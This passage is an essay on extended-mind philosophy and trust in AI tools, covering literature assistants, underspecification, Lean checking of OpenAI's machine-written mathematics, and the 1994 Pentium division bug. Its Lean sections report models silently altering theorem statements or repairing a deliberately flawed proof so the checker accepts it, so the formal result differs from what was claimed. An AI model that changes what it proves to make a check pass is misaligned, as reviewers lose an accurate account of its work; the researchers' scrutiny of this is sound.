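The extended mind view doesn't require anyone to lose the inner skill, however. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, imagine that Inga also starts to use a notebook, though she could have remembered the address. They see no reason to call her use less extended than Otto's. In the same way, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is extending their thinking even if they could have done it in their head. So a profession can have all the benefits of extension while some of its members keep the skill as a fallback. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*,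 the abstract of a 2026 conference paper, would protect particular skills for a different reason, which is that they make up individual or collective autonomy. Making informed decisions over a lifetime is one example. Pocket calculators clearly don't threaten skills of this kind. One of the paper's four arguments concerns an electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronic equipment but would not harm Otto's paper notebook.

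### An assistant that reads the literature

Suppose a medical researcher asks an AI assistant every morning what the literature has found about a drug for memory loss, and lets it propose the statistical analysis for the next trial. The assistant is always available and answers in seconds. *Reclaim your extended mind*, a blog post by someone who works with AI agents every day, finds that such agents meet Clark and Chalmers' conditions almost perfectly. As evidence of automatic endorsement, the writer reports tending to trust the agents to do the right thing. That is a fair reading of the condition, which requires only that people trust a tool, whether or not they should.

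Other features of the assistant fit much worse. Otto's notebook gives the same address every time, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose the researcher asks the assistant the same question on ten mornings, and it answers seven times that the drug works and three times that the evidence is mixed. Otto's notebook entry settles what he believed the night before he looked it up, but nothing settles what the researcher believed the night before asking, unless the researcher remembers the previous day's answer. In that case, the belief is in the researcher's own head.

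Answers can also depend on settings that the user never sees. Smart and colleagues built a system called Digital Andy by linking an OpenAI model to 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words. For each question, the software fetched the most relevant passages and gave them to the model. When it searched paragraph by paragraph, Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo. When it searched by whole sections, with the same model and publications, it fetched nothing that mentioned Lolo, and the answer didn't recognise that Clark had a cat. The researchers could see why because their software listed the passages it had fetched. In a summary of drug trials, a similar omission would look like a lack of evidence.

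The company that runs an assistant can replace the model behind it, perhaps without changing the assistant's name or interface. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that somebody had slipped into his notebook, and they offer no firm answer. An ordinary update raises the same question for users of a hosted assistant. Clark also notes that Temp's good record is fragile in a way an observer would not expect, because the hidden helper might fall ill or decide to stop. A researcher who depends on a commercial model is in Temp's position, with the company as the helper. Sterelny's objection applies as well, because the company may have its own reasons for changing what the model tells people.

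Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a further condition for counting a tool as part of the mind. Otto's notebook is maintainable in the ordinary sense, since he can cross out a wrong address. Most users of a hosted model can complain about a wrong answer but cannot make sure the model won't repeat it.

The researcher could limit the assistant to papers they have read and saved. That would come closer to past endorsement, since the researcher would have judged each paper once. Smart and colleagues point out that the same external store can serve several models unchanged, so the collection would also outlast any particular model. But people mostly want a literature assistant to find papers they haven't read.

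It is also unclear whether Clark's unconscious tracking can work here. Suppose a researcher uses 500 summaries a year, 2% of them contain a serious error, and one error in ten comes to light. The researcher then learns of about one error a year. If a new version doubles the error rate, that becomes two a year. But chance alone would produce two or more in about one year in four even without a change, so nobody could tell from experience that the assistant had got worse. Thoroughly checking 50 of the summaries would also find, on average, one error before the change and two after it. Such a check would expose a more serious rise, from 2% to 20%, but the researcher would have to do it deliberately.

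An assistant that proposes analyses may also reverse the roles of person and tool. Smart and colleagues concluded that Digital Andy was probably not an extended system, because the model did not look anything up. The surrounding software fetched the passages, called the model and received its answer, so one could equally well regard the model as part of the software's extended system. They did not all agree on how much this matters. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that in extended thinking the human organism remains the "core and currently the most active element". A researcher who asks questions and follows up the answers fits that description. If the assistant reads the papers, designs the analysis and stops only to ask for approval, the researcher is in much the same position as the model inside Digital Andy.

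### Trusting the assistant or checking it

Clark's dilemma is sharper for the assistant. If the researcher endorses its summaries automatically, the assistant may count as part of their mind, but nobody is checking it. If the researcher opens the papers behind every summary, the assistant is only something they consult, and the skill of reading the literature is still their own. Defenders who say that the skill has safely moved into the assistant need the researcher to both trust the summaries automatically and check them.

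*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* accepts the second half of the dilemma. It argues that because language models are overconfident, people should not endorse their output automatically, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". The paper prefers the term "AI extender", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, for a tool that adds to a person's abilities without needing their automatic trust. The term comes with a list of risks: the extended ability may wither, the user may become dependent, and somebody may manipulate the user through the tool.

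Hila (2025) requires more in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*. A reliable source contributes to the rationality of a group, Hila argues, but only reasons available to the believer produce knowledge. On this view, a researcher who trusts an excellent assistant would not know what the literature has found, however often the summaries were right. This seems too strict as a general rule, because it implies that Jenny does not know the way to her hotel and that most users of logarithm tables did not know the products they calculated. It is more plausible for research, where colleagues expect a scientist to be able to say why a claim is true. As remedies, Hila proposes norms for individuals and institutions, and in some cases binding rules.

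Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think the old categories don't fit work that lies between what a person intends from within and what an ordinary tool extends, which they call "midtended". A paragraph that a researcher starts and a model finishes is an example, since the researcher didn't write all of it and a calculator couldn't have produced it. The word describes this situation well, but it doesn't settle who should check the paragraph.

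People can trust a record without rechecking it if someone checked it earlier and it hasn't changed since. Otto made sure the address was right when he wrote it down, and has trusted it since. Babbage's readers checked the proofs of his table so that engineers could use it without checking it again. An AI assistant composes each answer when asked, so nobody can check that answer in advance. People can only examine beforehand how well the system has done on other questions.

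## Whether the tool has a specification to be checked against

A calculator, like a language model, produces its answers on demand. An engineer trusts its answer to 2.37 × 48.6, even though nobody checked that product beforehand, because the rules of multiplication already determine the right answer. Multiplication, like the logarithm table, has an undisputed specification. Critics of the calculator objection argue that language models have none, so nobody can verify them the way engineers verify a calculator. Defenders answer that people sensibly trust many things without a specification, including other people.

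### Division

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it cannot store most quotients exactly. Almost all processors follow a standard called IEEE 754, which specifies what to return instead. By default, this is the exact quotient rounded to the nearest number the computer can store, with a fixed rule for ties. Dividing one ordinary number by another therefore has one correct result, however the processor computes it.

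Suppose a machine keeps three digits and gives 2 ÷ 3 as 0.667. Someone who can multiply but not divide can check this. A correctly rounded answer is off by at most 0.0005, so multiplying it by 3 should give a result within 0.0015 of 2. Since 0.667 × 3 is 2.001, which misses by 0.001, 0.667 passes. The neighbouring answer 0.666 misses by 0.002 and fails. Jackson calls the contrast between the effort of finding an answer and that of checking one a beautiful idea in computer science. This contrast is also why an outsider with no access to a chip's design can show that the chip divides wrongly, as happened with Intel's Pentium in 1994.

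Engineers can check a tool against its specification by testing or by proof. If a tester tries 3,000 random divisions and finds no mistake, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand go wrong, which could still mean a great many errors. With 16-bit numbers there are only about 4.3 billion pairs, so a computer can try them all in seconds. But computers usually divide 64-bit numbers, and testing all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ pairs would take about 10²² years at a billion tests a second. A proof covers every pair by showing with algebra that the method always rounds correctly.

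The philosopher James Fetzer objected that such proofs cover less than they seem to. In *Program Verification* (1988), he distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract object, from a program running on a machine, which is a physical process. We can establish facts about the algorithm by logic, but we can learn how the machine will behave only from experience. A proof about a divider's design applies to a particular chip only if the chip matches the design, and a speck of dust in the factory can cause a mismatch. Fetzer concluded that using proof to guarantee completely how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

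Fetzer was right, but a proof still removes design mistakes, which are the hardest to find by comparing chips. Two chips with the same design fault give the same wrong answers, as copied logarithm tables did. A speck of dust affects only one chip, so comparing it with another reveals the fault. After the proof, the remaining doubts are about manufacture and wear, which engineers can check with ordinary tests. The calculator needs both proof and testing, and the specification makes both possible, since a tester also has to know the right answer.

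### What a trained model has instead

Nobody writes down what a language model should output for every input. Its developers choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the model's output is from the output they want on each training example. They then adjust billions of numbers inside the model until the average score is good. At first the examples are mostly passages of text, and the score depends on how much probability the model gave to the word that came next. Later training uses human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. The loss function defines the wanted output only for the training examples, so it is not a specification for every input, though people sometimes treat it as one.

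Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described the consequence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Many different models can fit the same data equally well, and the training process picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. One of their examples was a model of an epidemic. Suppose each case infects 0.3 people a day and a tenth of the sick recover each day, or each case infects 0.5 people a day and three tenths recover. Cases initially grow at the same rate in both versions, because 0.3 − 0.1 equals 0.5 − 0.3, so early figures cannot distinguish them. But the epidemic with slow recovery eventually infects about 94% of the population, and the one with fast recovery about 68%.

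D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks when they trained image classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. The classifiers scored almost alike on ordinary test images but diverged on altered ones, and networks for detecting diabetic eye disease diverged on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas later pointed out in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that a developer with many equally accurate models can choose the fairest. The networks of 2020 were much smaller than today's, and a model trained on far more varied data should meet fewer unfamiliar situations. But a good test score does not show how the model will do in the unfamiliar situations it does meet.

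Sometimes the missing specification is an advantage. Jackson notes that a model asked to program a friends feature for a social network will correctly assume that friendship is mutual and that users can see their own posts, even if the written instructions contradict this. A conventional tool would follow the instructions. The programmer saves effort but then has to find out how the model filled the gaps, which it often fills incorrectly.

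Whether a specification exists depends on the task as well as the tool. If someone asks a language model for 2.37 × 48.6, the specification is the correct product, and anyone with a calculator can check the reply. But most of what people ask of language models, such as summarising a literature or planning a study, falls in what Voinea and colleagues call "open semantic spaces", where nobody could write down the correct output in advance.

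### Trust based on a track record

Scientists already rely on computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend this practice with a view they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: standard methods of verifying and validating the program, tests of whether results survive small changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. On their view, scientists can be justified in trusting a simulation without being able to follow its inner workings.

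A tool without a specification can still earn trust if its output can be compared with what happens. Nobody has a specification for Thursday's weather, but forecasters have compared their predictions with the actual weather for decades, and an AI system that predicts the weather can earn trust in the same way. This is harder for tasks whose outcomes are seldom known. A literature assistant's errors rarely come to light, so there is almost no record of its successes and failures.

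In *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Eamon Duede asks what justifies scientists in relying on deep learning. He argues that their justification for relying on instruments doesn't apply, because a microscope's users can appeal to the principles of its construction, while nobody designed a trained network's inner workings in that way. Their justification for relying on human experts doesn't apply either, he argues. He thinks deep learning needs its own justification, which philosophers have yet to work out, but he does not conclude that it is unreliable.

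Defenders of the calculator objection can reply that human experts have no specification either. Nobody can write down the correct diagnosis for every possible patient, yet patients reasonably trust cardiologists. This shows that trust doesn't require a specification, but only some of the reasons for trusting cardiologists apply to a model.

Examiners rely on the fact that a person who can solve hard problems can almost always solve easy ones. This is less dependable for models. Jackson asked GPT-5.1 whether adding a number to a phone book and then removing it always leaves the book unchanged. It doesn't, because the number may already have been there, and removing it would then delete an old entry. On one run the model missed this, although it raised the subtler possibility that requests to a remote server might arrive in the wrong order. GPT-5.1 is a 2025 model and later ones may not make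 the same mistake, but an examiner who had seen only the subtler point would have overestimated GPT-5.1.

Responsibility is easier to transfer. When OpenAI published ten proofs by one of its models in August 2026, it wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model had generated the arguments and that the company took responsibility for their correctness. A company can take responsibility for its model's work much as a hospital does for its doctors' work.

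But nobody relies on responsibility alone. Even when a colleague is usually right, mathematicians ask for the reasons before accepting a proof, and referees go through them. Someone who wants to trust AI as we trust experts should therefore want its work checked in the same way. In mathematics, a machine can now do much of that checking.

### An unreliable writer and a small checker

Lean is a programming language in which people can state theorems and write proofs precisely enough for a small core program, the kernel, to check every step. The kernel rejects a proof with a gap unless the writer has marked the gap with the keyword "sorry" or assumed something extra as an axiom, and other people can search for both.

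The rate of errors that get through is, as before, *p*(1 − *d*), the tool's error rate times the share that nobody catches. If the checker catches practically every faulty proof, *d* is close to 1 and it hardly matters how unreliable the writer is. A model that fails 999 times and succeeds once still delivers one sound proof. Fetzer's objection applies to the kernel too, since it is a program running on a physical computer. But anyone can check the proof again on another machine, or with a checker someone else wrote, which is the kind of independent confirmation that Babbage lacked.

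In February 2026, after trying its model on ten research problems, OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Experts are scarce and models write proofs quickly, so checking the proofs in Lean was an obvious alternative. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom, a start-up whose work has appeared in such journals, pairs human-readable proofs with Lean versions.

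### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. The model had been working through roughly 4,000 problems set by OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI called the collection raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

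Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there would be more. The 17 manuscripts are just over 2% of the total, but that figure covers only the problems people had found within two days and is a poor guide to how many there are.

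In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the majority, which had no Lean proof. Some manuscripts were hard to check because they were hard to understand. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop.

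In *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside review of what the Lean proofs cover, Xie used an AI system to read 38 of the most prominent families. Nineteen were labelled as having a formalized headline result, and in five more the Lean files covered only a companion result. The manuscript on the Mahler conjectures, which concern the volumes of convex shapes, claims both the symmetric and general cases, but Xie lists Lean coverage for only the symmetric case. Xie did not run the Lean files, and notes that OpenAI's catalogue gives their review status as "unchecked".

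Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's projects and measured the proofs inside. Intermediate claims made the proof longer in 40% of the proofs, compared with 13% in mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. The extra length doesn't affect the kernel's check, but it matters to anyone who hopes to learn from the proof why the theorem is true.

A Lean file can also prove something slightly different from what the manuscript claims. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection. The manuscript requires a geometric object to be two-dimensional, but the Lean version drops that requirement, a documented change. Dropping a condition can make a theorem stronger or weaker. A theorem about all cats becomes stronger if it covers all animals, but a proof that a black cat exists becomes weaker if the cat can be any colour. The kernel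 accepts either version if the proof is valid, so somebody has to read the statement to check that it matches the manuscript.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-studied mismatch comes from a proof that OpenAI had released a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether their solutions can break down in finite time. OpenAI announced that they can, and published a paper with Lean files that it described as formalizations of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the paper with the Lean files.

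They begin with a school exercise, proving that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof, which factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), but their original argument is still wrong. The model's task was to produce something that Lean accepts, so repairing the argument counted as success.

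Bastounis and colleagues found similar substitutions in the Navier–Stokes files. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The paper also bounds the effect of pressure using one measure of the flow, while the Lean version uses a second measure as well and has a different proof. The researchers had GPT-6 Astra look for such discrepancies, which took about three minutes each time, and compared the paper with the Lean code themselves. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

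According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the mismatch is harmless to anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not to a mathematician who uses the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives in another problem, because the Lean theorem they cite does not establish that lemma. The calculator objection concerns tools that people use for answers, and here the answer may be reliable even though the explanation is not.

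Translating ordinary mathematical prose faithfully into Lean means resolving its ambiguities. Bastounis and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, this is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. The result rules out an automatic translator that is right about every possible text, but it doesn't establish how often a translator is right about the texts mathematicians actually write. Human translators face the same ambiguities.

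### Reading the statement

With Lean, an expert can read a theorem's statement and the definitions it uses instead of following the proof. The definitions matter because a theorem about "fluids" is of little use if the file defines a fluid oddly. This can greatly reduce the reading. For example, the main theorem in a Lean project on Brownian motion depends on 227 definitions and results, and *LeanReviewBench* describes a tool that picks out 14 of them for a person to read.

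People still make mistakes when they write formal specifications. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians wrote the statements of 50 theorems from a leading journal in Lean and reviewed one another's work. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In seven other cases, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A public collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 corrections by October 2026.

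Letting an AI write the statement as well as the proof adds a further risk, because it can change the statement until it becomes provable. In the system that *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes, statements could change in this way during proof-writing. Four experts compared the finished Lean files with the original papers and found 21 discrepancies in files that compiled without gaps. An added assumption counted as a discrepancy only if the paper did not support it.

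The usual safeguard is to settle the statement before anyone tries to prove it. On the public leaderboard that Lean hosts, people review each problem before adding it, and software checks the submitted proofs. *KAPPA* (2026) applies a similar rule to statistics papers. It also separates results proved outright from those that rest on something the statistics paper cites or asserts without proof, so readers can see exactly what they still have to trust.

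AI audits caught mistakes that the mathematicians had missed, which might be a reason to hand over the reading as well. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) goes some way towards this, using ordinary software to check that proofs are complete and a language model to judge whether a Lean statement matches the paper's. This seems sensible as a second check. In the *Annals* project, people confirmed each finding themselves, and confirming a reported mistake is easier than finding one. But the audit itself has no specification. The theorem's intended meaning exists only in the paper and in mathematicians' minds, so if a model misses a mismatch, nothing comparable to the kernel will catch the error.

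OpenAI's next large claim, announced in late October, was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes one weak kind of existence unless the proof also establishes certain properties of the theory, and argues that OpenAI proved only the weak kind. The post is a polemic, and the headlines it complains about suggest that the physicists take a much more favourable view. The dispute is about whether the formal theorem is what the press release calls it, so Lean cannot resolve it even if every line of the proof is right.

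### Evidence that would decide it

For machine-checked mathematics, even a small audit would be useful. An independent auditor could draw 50 of OpenAI's formalized results at random and ask specialists to write down, from the earlier literature, what each theorem should say, then compare their versions with the Lean statements. If all 50 matched, the true rate of mismatches would probably be below 6%, and one could reasonably treat a Lean certificate much like a calculator's display. If the rate were like the 22% in the *Annals* project, someone would have to read every statement before relying on it. For the results without Lean proofs, Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. The most useful would be the cases where the model presented a false proof as complete, because they would show how often its unchecked claims are wrong.

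Where no specification exists, the disagreement is about whether a good record on some questions carries over to others. Researchers could test this by taking several models that score alike on current tests and giving them questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the results of clinical trials still running. If the models again did about equally well, and as well as their scores suggested, Durán and Formanek's kind of evidence would serve most of the purpose of a specification. If their results varied widely, as the image classifiers' did, a good score would not reliably predict performance on new questions. The experiment would need repeating for each new model. It could not cover questions that stay unanswered unless someone investigates. For example, to find out whether a literature review has left out an important paper, somebody would still have to search the literature independently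 and compare.

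## How the Pentium division bug was caught

People agree on what the correct answer to a division is, but the Pentium processors Intel sold from 1993 until late 1994 got some divisions wrong. Defenders of the calculator objection can point out that a user caught the fault, Intel replaced the chips and hardly anyone was harmed. Critics can reply that only one of roughly a million Pentium users noticed.

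### Two sums that should have agreed

That user was Thomas Nicely, a professor of mathematics at Lynchburg College in Virginia. He was studying twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The sum of their reciprocals (1/11, 1/13, 1/17, 1/19 and so on) approaches a limit that mathematicians know only imprecisely, and he wanted a better value. According to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, he also wanted to show that personal computers were as good as supercomputers for this kind of research. Nicely (2011) recalls in *Pentium FDIV flaw* that he began in March 1993 with a group of computers, most of which had Intel's older 486 processor, and added a Pentium a year later.

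Nobody knew the right answer to Nicely's main question, so he built checks into the program. It counted the primes up to various limits so he could compare the totals with published counts. It also calculated every reciprocal twice, once to 19 digits with the processor's floating-point unit, the part that handles fractions, and once to 26 decimal places with slower software that worked in whole numbers.

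On 13 June 1994 he found that his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published one. He suspected his own program, which had about 3,000 lines, and spent the summer searching it for errors. He found that the compiler, the software that translated his program into machine instructions, produced wrong code with certain settings, and for some time he thought this explained the discrepancy. He worked around the fault, rewrote parts of the program to carry more digits, and started again on 10 September.

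On 4 October Nicely noticed that the Pentium and a 486 gave different sums for the twin primes below a trillion. Accumulated rounding errors normally cause small differences, but this one was orders of magnitude larger than rounding should produce. Comparing the ordinary sum with the high-precision sum on the Pentium had been a weaker check, because the two differed by less than he expected from rounding. The high-precision software worked in whole numbers but also did a little floating-point arithmetic, so the fault had slightly corrupted both sums. Like the compilers of logarithm tables, he had been comparing two sources that shared a mistake.

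He located the error by trial and error and then by binary search, repeatedly splitting a range in half and keeping the half that contained the discrepancy. Thirty halvings reduce a billion numbers to one. The search ended at the twin primes 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. The Pentium's reciprocals of both were wrong, by about three parts in a billion according to Deley's *The Pentium division Flaw*.

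MathWorks dates the trouble with the reciprocals to June. Nicely's own chronology is more detailed and separates the wrong prime count in June from the trouble with the reciprocals. He thinks the wrong count probably came from the chip's instructions for finding remainders, which use the same circuit as division.

### Ruling out other causes

The wrong reciprocal could have come from something other than the processor. Nicely first suspected the compiler again, but the error persisted when he switched off its optimizations. He then tried running the program with the floating-point unit disabled. The error remained, which seemed to rule out the chip, but he later concluded that he had not disabled the unit properly. He also suspected the PCI bus, which carries data between the processor and other components, because the trade press had reported that it corrupted data in some Pentium machines.

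He eliminated these possibilities in a week. On 17 October he saw the same error on a colleague's new Pentium, which had a motherboard from another manufacturer. Over the next two days he ruled out the compiler by reproducing the error in a different programming language and in a spreadsheet. He also found that the error disappeared when he actually disabled the floating-point unit. On 21 October a 486 with a PCI bus divided correctly. The next day he tried a Pentium on display in an office supply shop, and it made the error too.

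This was slow, but it was reasonable for Nicely to start with his own program. He estimates that a wrong result on a Pentium was between a thousand and a million times more likely to come from software than from the processor. The compiler fault was real and seemed to explain the June discrepancy, so a less persistent researcher would have had good reason to stop there.

On 24 October Nicely called Intel's technical support. Deley reports that his contact later told him Intel had reproduced the error on one of its own machines, but that nobody had reported or observed it before. On 28 October an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, a local nuclear technology firm, found the fault in all of the firm's new Pentiums. On 30 October, still without an explanation from Intel, Nicely emailed about a dozen people likely to have access to other Pentiums and asked them to test for the error. Most never replied,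 but one passed the message on, and somebody posted it to an online forum. Terje Mathisen, a programmer in Oslo, confirmed the error within hours of hearing about it.

On 2 November an Intel manager told Nicely that the company had already noticed the problem in its own tests and that corrected chips were on the way. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, dates the discovery to May 1994 and suspects that people at Intel found the fault more than once. The company considered it trivial, changed the design of later chips and told neither its customers nor, apparently, its own support desk. Specialists with the right tests had therefore detected the error months before October, but this did not help the people using the faulty chips.

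### Division with a lookup table

The Pentium divided about twice as fast as the 486 because it used a method called SRT, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. The hard step in long division is choosing each digit of the answer. To divide 5,916 by 204, a pupil first asks how many times 204 goes into 591. The pupil might guess 3 from the leading digits, 59 and 20, but 3 times 204 is 612, which is too much, so the pupil has to change the 3 to a 2.

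SRT keeps the 3. Subtracting 612 from 591 leaves −21, and bringing down the 6 gives −210 + 6, or −204. Since the remainder is negative, the next digit can be negative too, and here it is −1. The answer is 30 − 1, or 29, which is correct. Because a digit only needs to be close, the processor can choose it by looking up the leading digits of the remainder and the divisor in a table.

The Pentium divided in base 4, using digits from −2 to 2. Its built-in table had 2,048 cells, about half of which were supposed to hold a digit. The designers believed no division could reach the rest, so they left those at 0. Five cells on the table's upper edge held 0 when they should have held 2.

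SRT cannot recover from that. No later digit can be larger than 2, and each counts for a quarter as much as the one before, so together they can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3 of a unit, too little to replace the missing 2. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) corrects a popular belief that SRT repairs its own mistakes. SRT allows a choice of digit in some places, but it never recovers from an invalid one.

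The Pentium rarely divided wrongly, even though five of its 2,048 cells were bad. Edelman proves that a division can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly beneath it, which is itself hard to reach. The divisor must also have six 1s in a row at a particular place in its binary form. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, found that no error occurs before the ninth step, after the chip has produced eight correct base-4 digits. Even the worst errors therefore first affect about the fifth significant decimal digit.

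### The test case

In early November Andreas Kaiser, in Germany, posted a list of about two dozen numbers whose reciprocals the Pentium got wrong. Tim Coe, an engineer at Vitesse Semiconductor who had designed dividers himself, worked out from the list which division method Intel must have used. He built a model that reproduced every error, then used it to look for worse ones and found what became the most famous example, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. He did not own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and borrowed a demonstration machine to test the prediction.

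The correct quotient is 1.333820449 to nine decimal places, but a faulty Pentium gave 1.333739069, about 61 parts per million too low. A rough estimate would not catch this, since 4.2 ÷ 3.1 is about 1.35. Multiplying back would catch it, because the faulty quotient times 3,145,727 is 4,195,579, which is 256 less than the original 4,195,835. Anyone with a faulty Pentium and a spreadsheet could reproduce the error.

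### A copying slip or a wrong boundary

Intel published its explanation on 30 November in a white paper, Sharangpani and Barton (1994), *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*. According to the paper, a script (a short program) that copied the finished table into the chip's design had left out a few entries. Mike Schmit, a programmer who had written a book on the Pentium, told Dr. Dobb's that the mistake "wasn't a conceptual design error" and did not change his confidence in Intel's engineers.

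Shirriff thinks it was a conceptual error. He examined a faulty chip under a microscope, worked out the table's contents from the pattern of transistors, and found that 16 entries were missing instead of five. All 16 lie along the table's upper edge, as they would if the boundary there were slightly misplaced. To save time, the divider adds up only the leading digits of the remainder before each lookup, so it can land one cell too low. The designers allowed for this by shifting some of the table's boundaries down by one cell, but they seem to have also shifted the top boundary, which should have stayed where it was. By coincidence, no division can reach 11 of the missing entries, so only five cause errors.

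Pratt had already suspected the same mistake in 1995, from the pattern of wrong answers. Shirriff suggests that Intel's account is technically true but misleading, because the "script" may have been the program that generated the table using the wrong boundary. His evidence is strong, since a copying accident would be unlikely to drop 16 entries where a mathematical mistake would, but he inferred the cause from the chip, without Intel's design records. Robert Colwell, who led the design of a later Intel processor, says instead that engineers shrank the table to save space, relying on a faulty proof that this was safe. Shirriff doubts this, partly because the engineers could have removed the table's unused rows first.

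Comparing the chip with the intended table would have exposed the fault if a script had dropped entries from the table, but not if the intended table was itself wrong. The Pentium contained a circuit that tested the table by combining its contents into a check number, and faulty chips passed because they held what the designers intended. Pratt adds that testers who believe a cell is unreachable will not write a test for it. He also thinks that hand-checked proofs can do harm, because people who trust them see less need for a machine-checked one.

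A better test would start from what division should produce. Edelman mentions two such tests, William Kahan's program, which tries divisions near the boundaries of the table, where mistakes are most likely, and Randal Bryant's method, which checks logically that the remainder always stays within the permitted range. Edelman is still forgiving, calling the bug "an easy mistake to make, and a difficult one to catch".

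### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

Intel argued that the error hardly mattered. It calculated that about one in nine billion divisions would go wrong if every possible pair of numbers was equally likely, and assumed that a spreadsheet user does about 1,000 divisions a day. Such a user would see an error about once every nine million days. Intel put this at 27,000 years, though it is closer to 25,000.

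On 12 December IBM, which also made a competing processor, suspended its sales of Pentium computers and published its own estimate. IBM Research (1994) objected that people do not divide random numbers but work with dollars and cents, which a computer usually cannot store exactly in binary. Subtracting 1.1 from 4.1, for example, gives a number slightly below 3 whose binary form contains a long row of 1s, the pattern that puts a divisor at risk. From trials with such sums, IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 was at risk and that one numerator in 100,000 would then cause an error, or one division in 100 million. It also assumed that a user spends 15 minutes a day recalculating at nearly 4,700 divisions a second, or 4.2 million divisions a day.

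The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 400,000. Most of the gap comes from the number of divisions, since IBM's workload is 4,200 times Intel's and its error rate is only 90 times Intel's.

| Chance of an error per division | Divisions a day | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Intel: 1 in 9 billion | Intel: 1,000 | about 25,000 years |
| IBM: 1 in 100 million | Intel: 1,000 | about 270 years |
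| Intel: 1 in 9 billion | IBM: 4.2 million | about 6 years |
| IBM: 1 in 100 million | IBM: 4.2 million | 24 days |

Pratt showed how much the error rate depends on the data. Starting with the number 1, he had a computer repeatedly add, subtract, multiply and divide at random, reusing the stored results. Twelve of about 50 million divisions went wrong, or one in four million. Some of the wrong results spread into later calculations and caused about 1,700 more errors. Counting those, the rate was one in 30,000. Pratt also tried dividing "bruised" whole numbers, the numbers from 1 to 100 with a millionth subtracted from each. About one in 400 of these divisions was wrong by at least a millionth of the result.

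Shirriff considers bruised numbers, such as 4.999999, contrived, and argues that people whose data are already slightly off have no reason to complain about a little more inaccuracy. The second argument is weakened by the fact that the chip's error can be much larger than the one caused by the data. Dividing 4.999999 by 14.999999 should give 0.33333329, which is about 0.00000004 below one third. The Pentium gave 0.333329, an error roughly a hundred times larger. But Shirriff seems right that few people divide such numbers all day.

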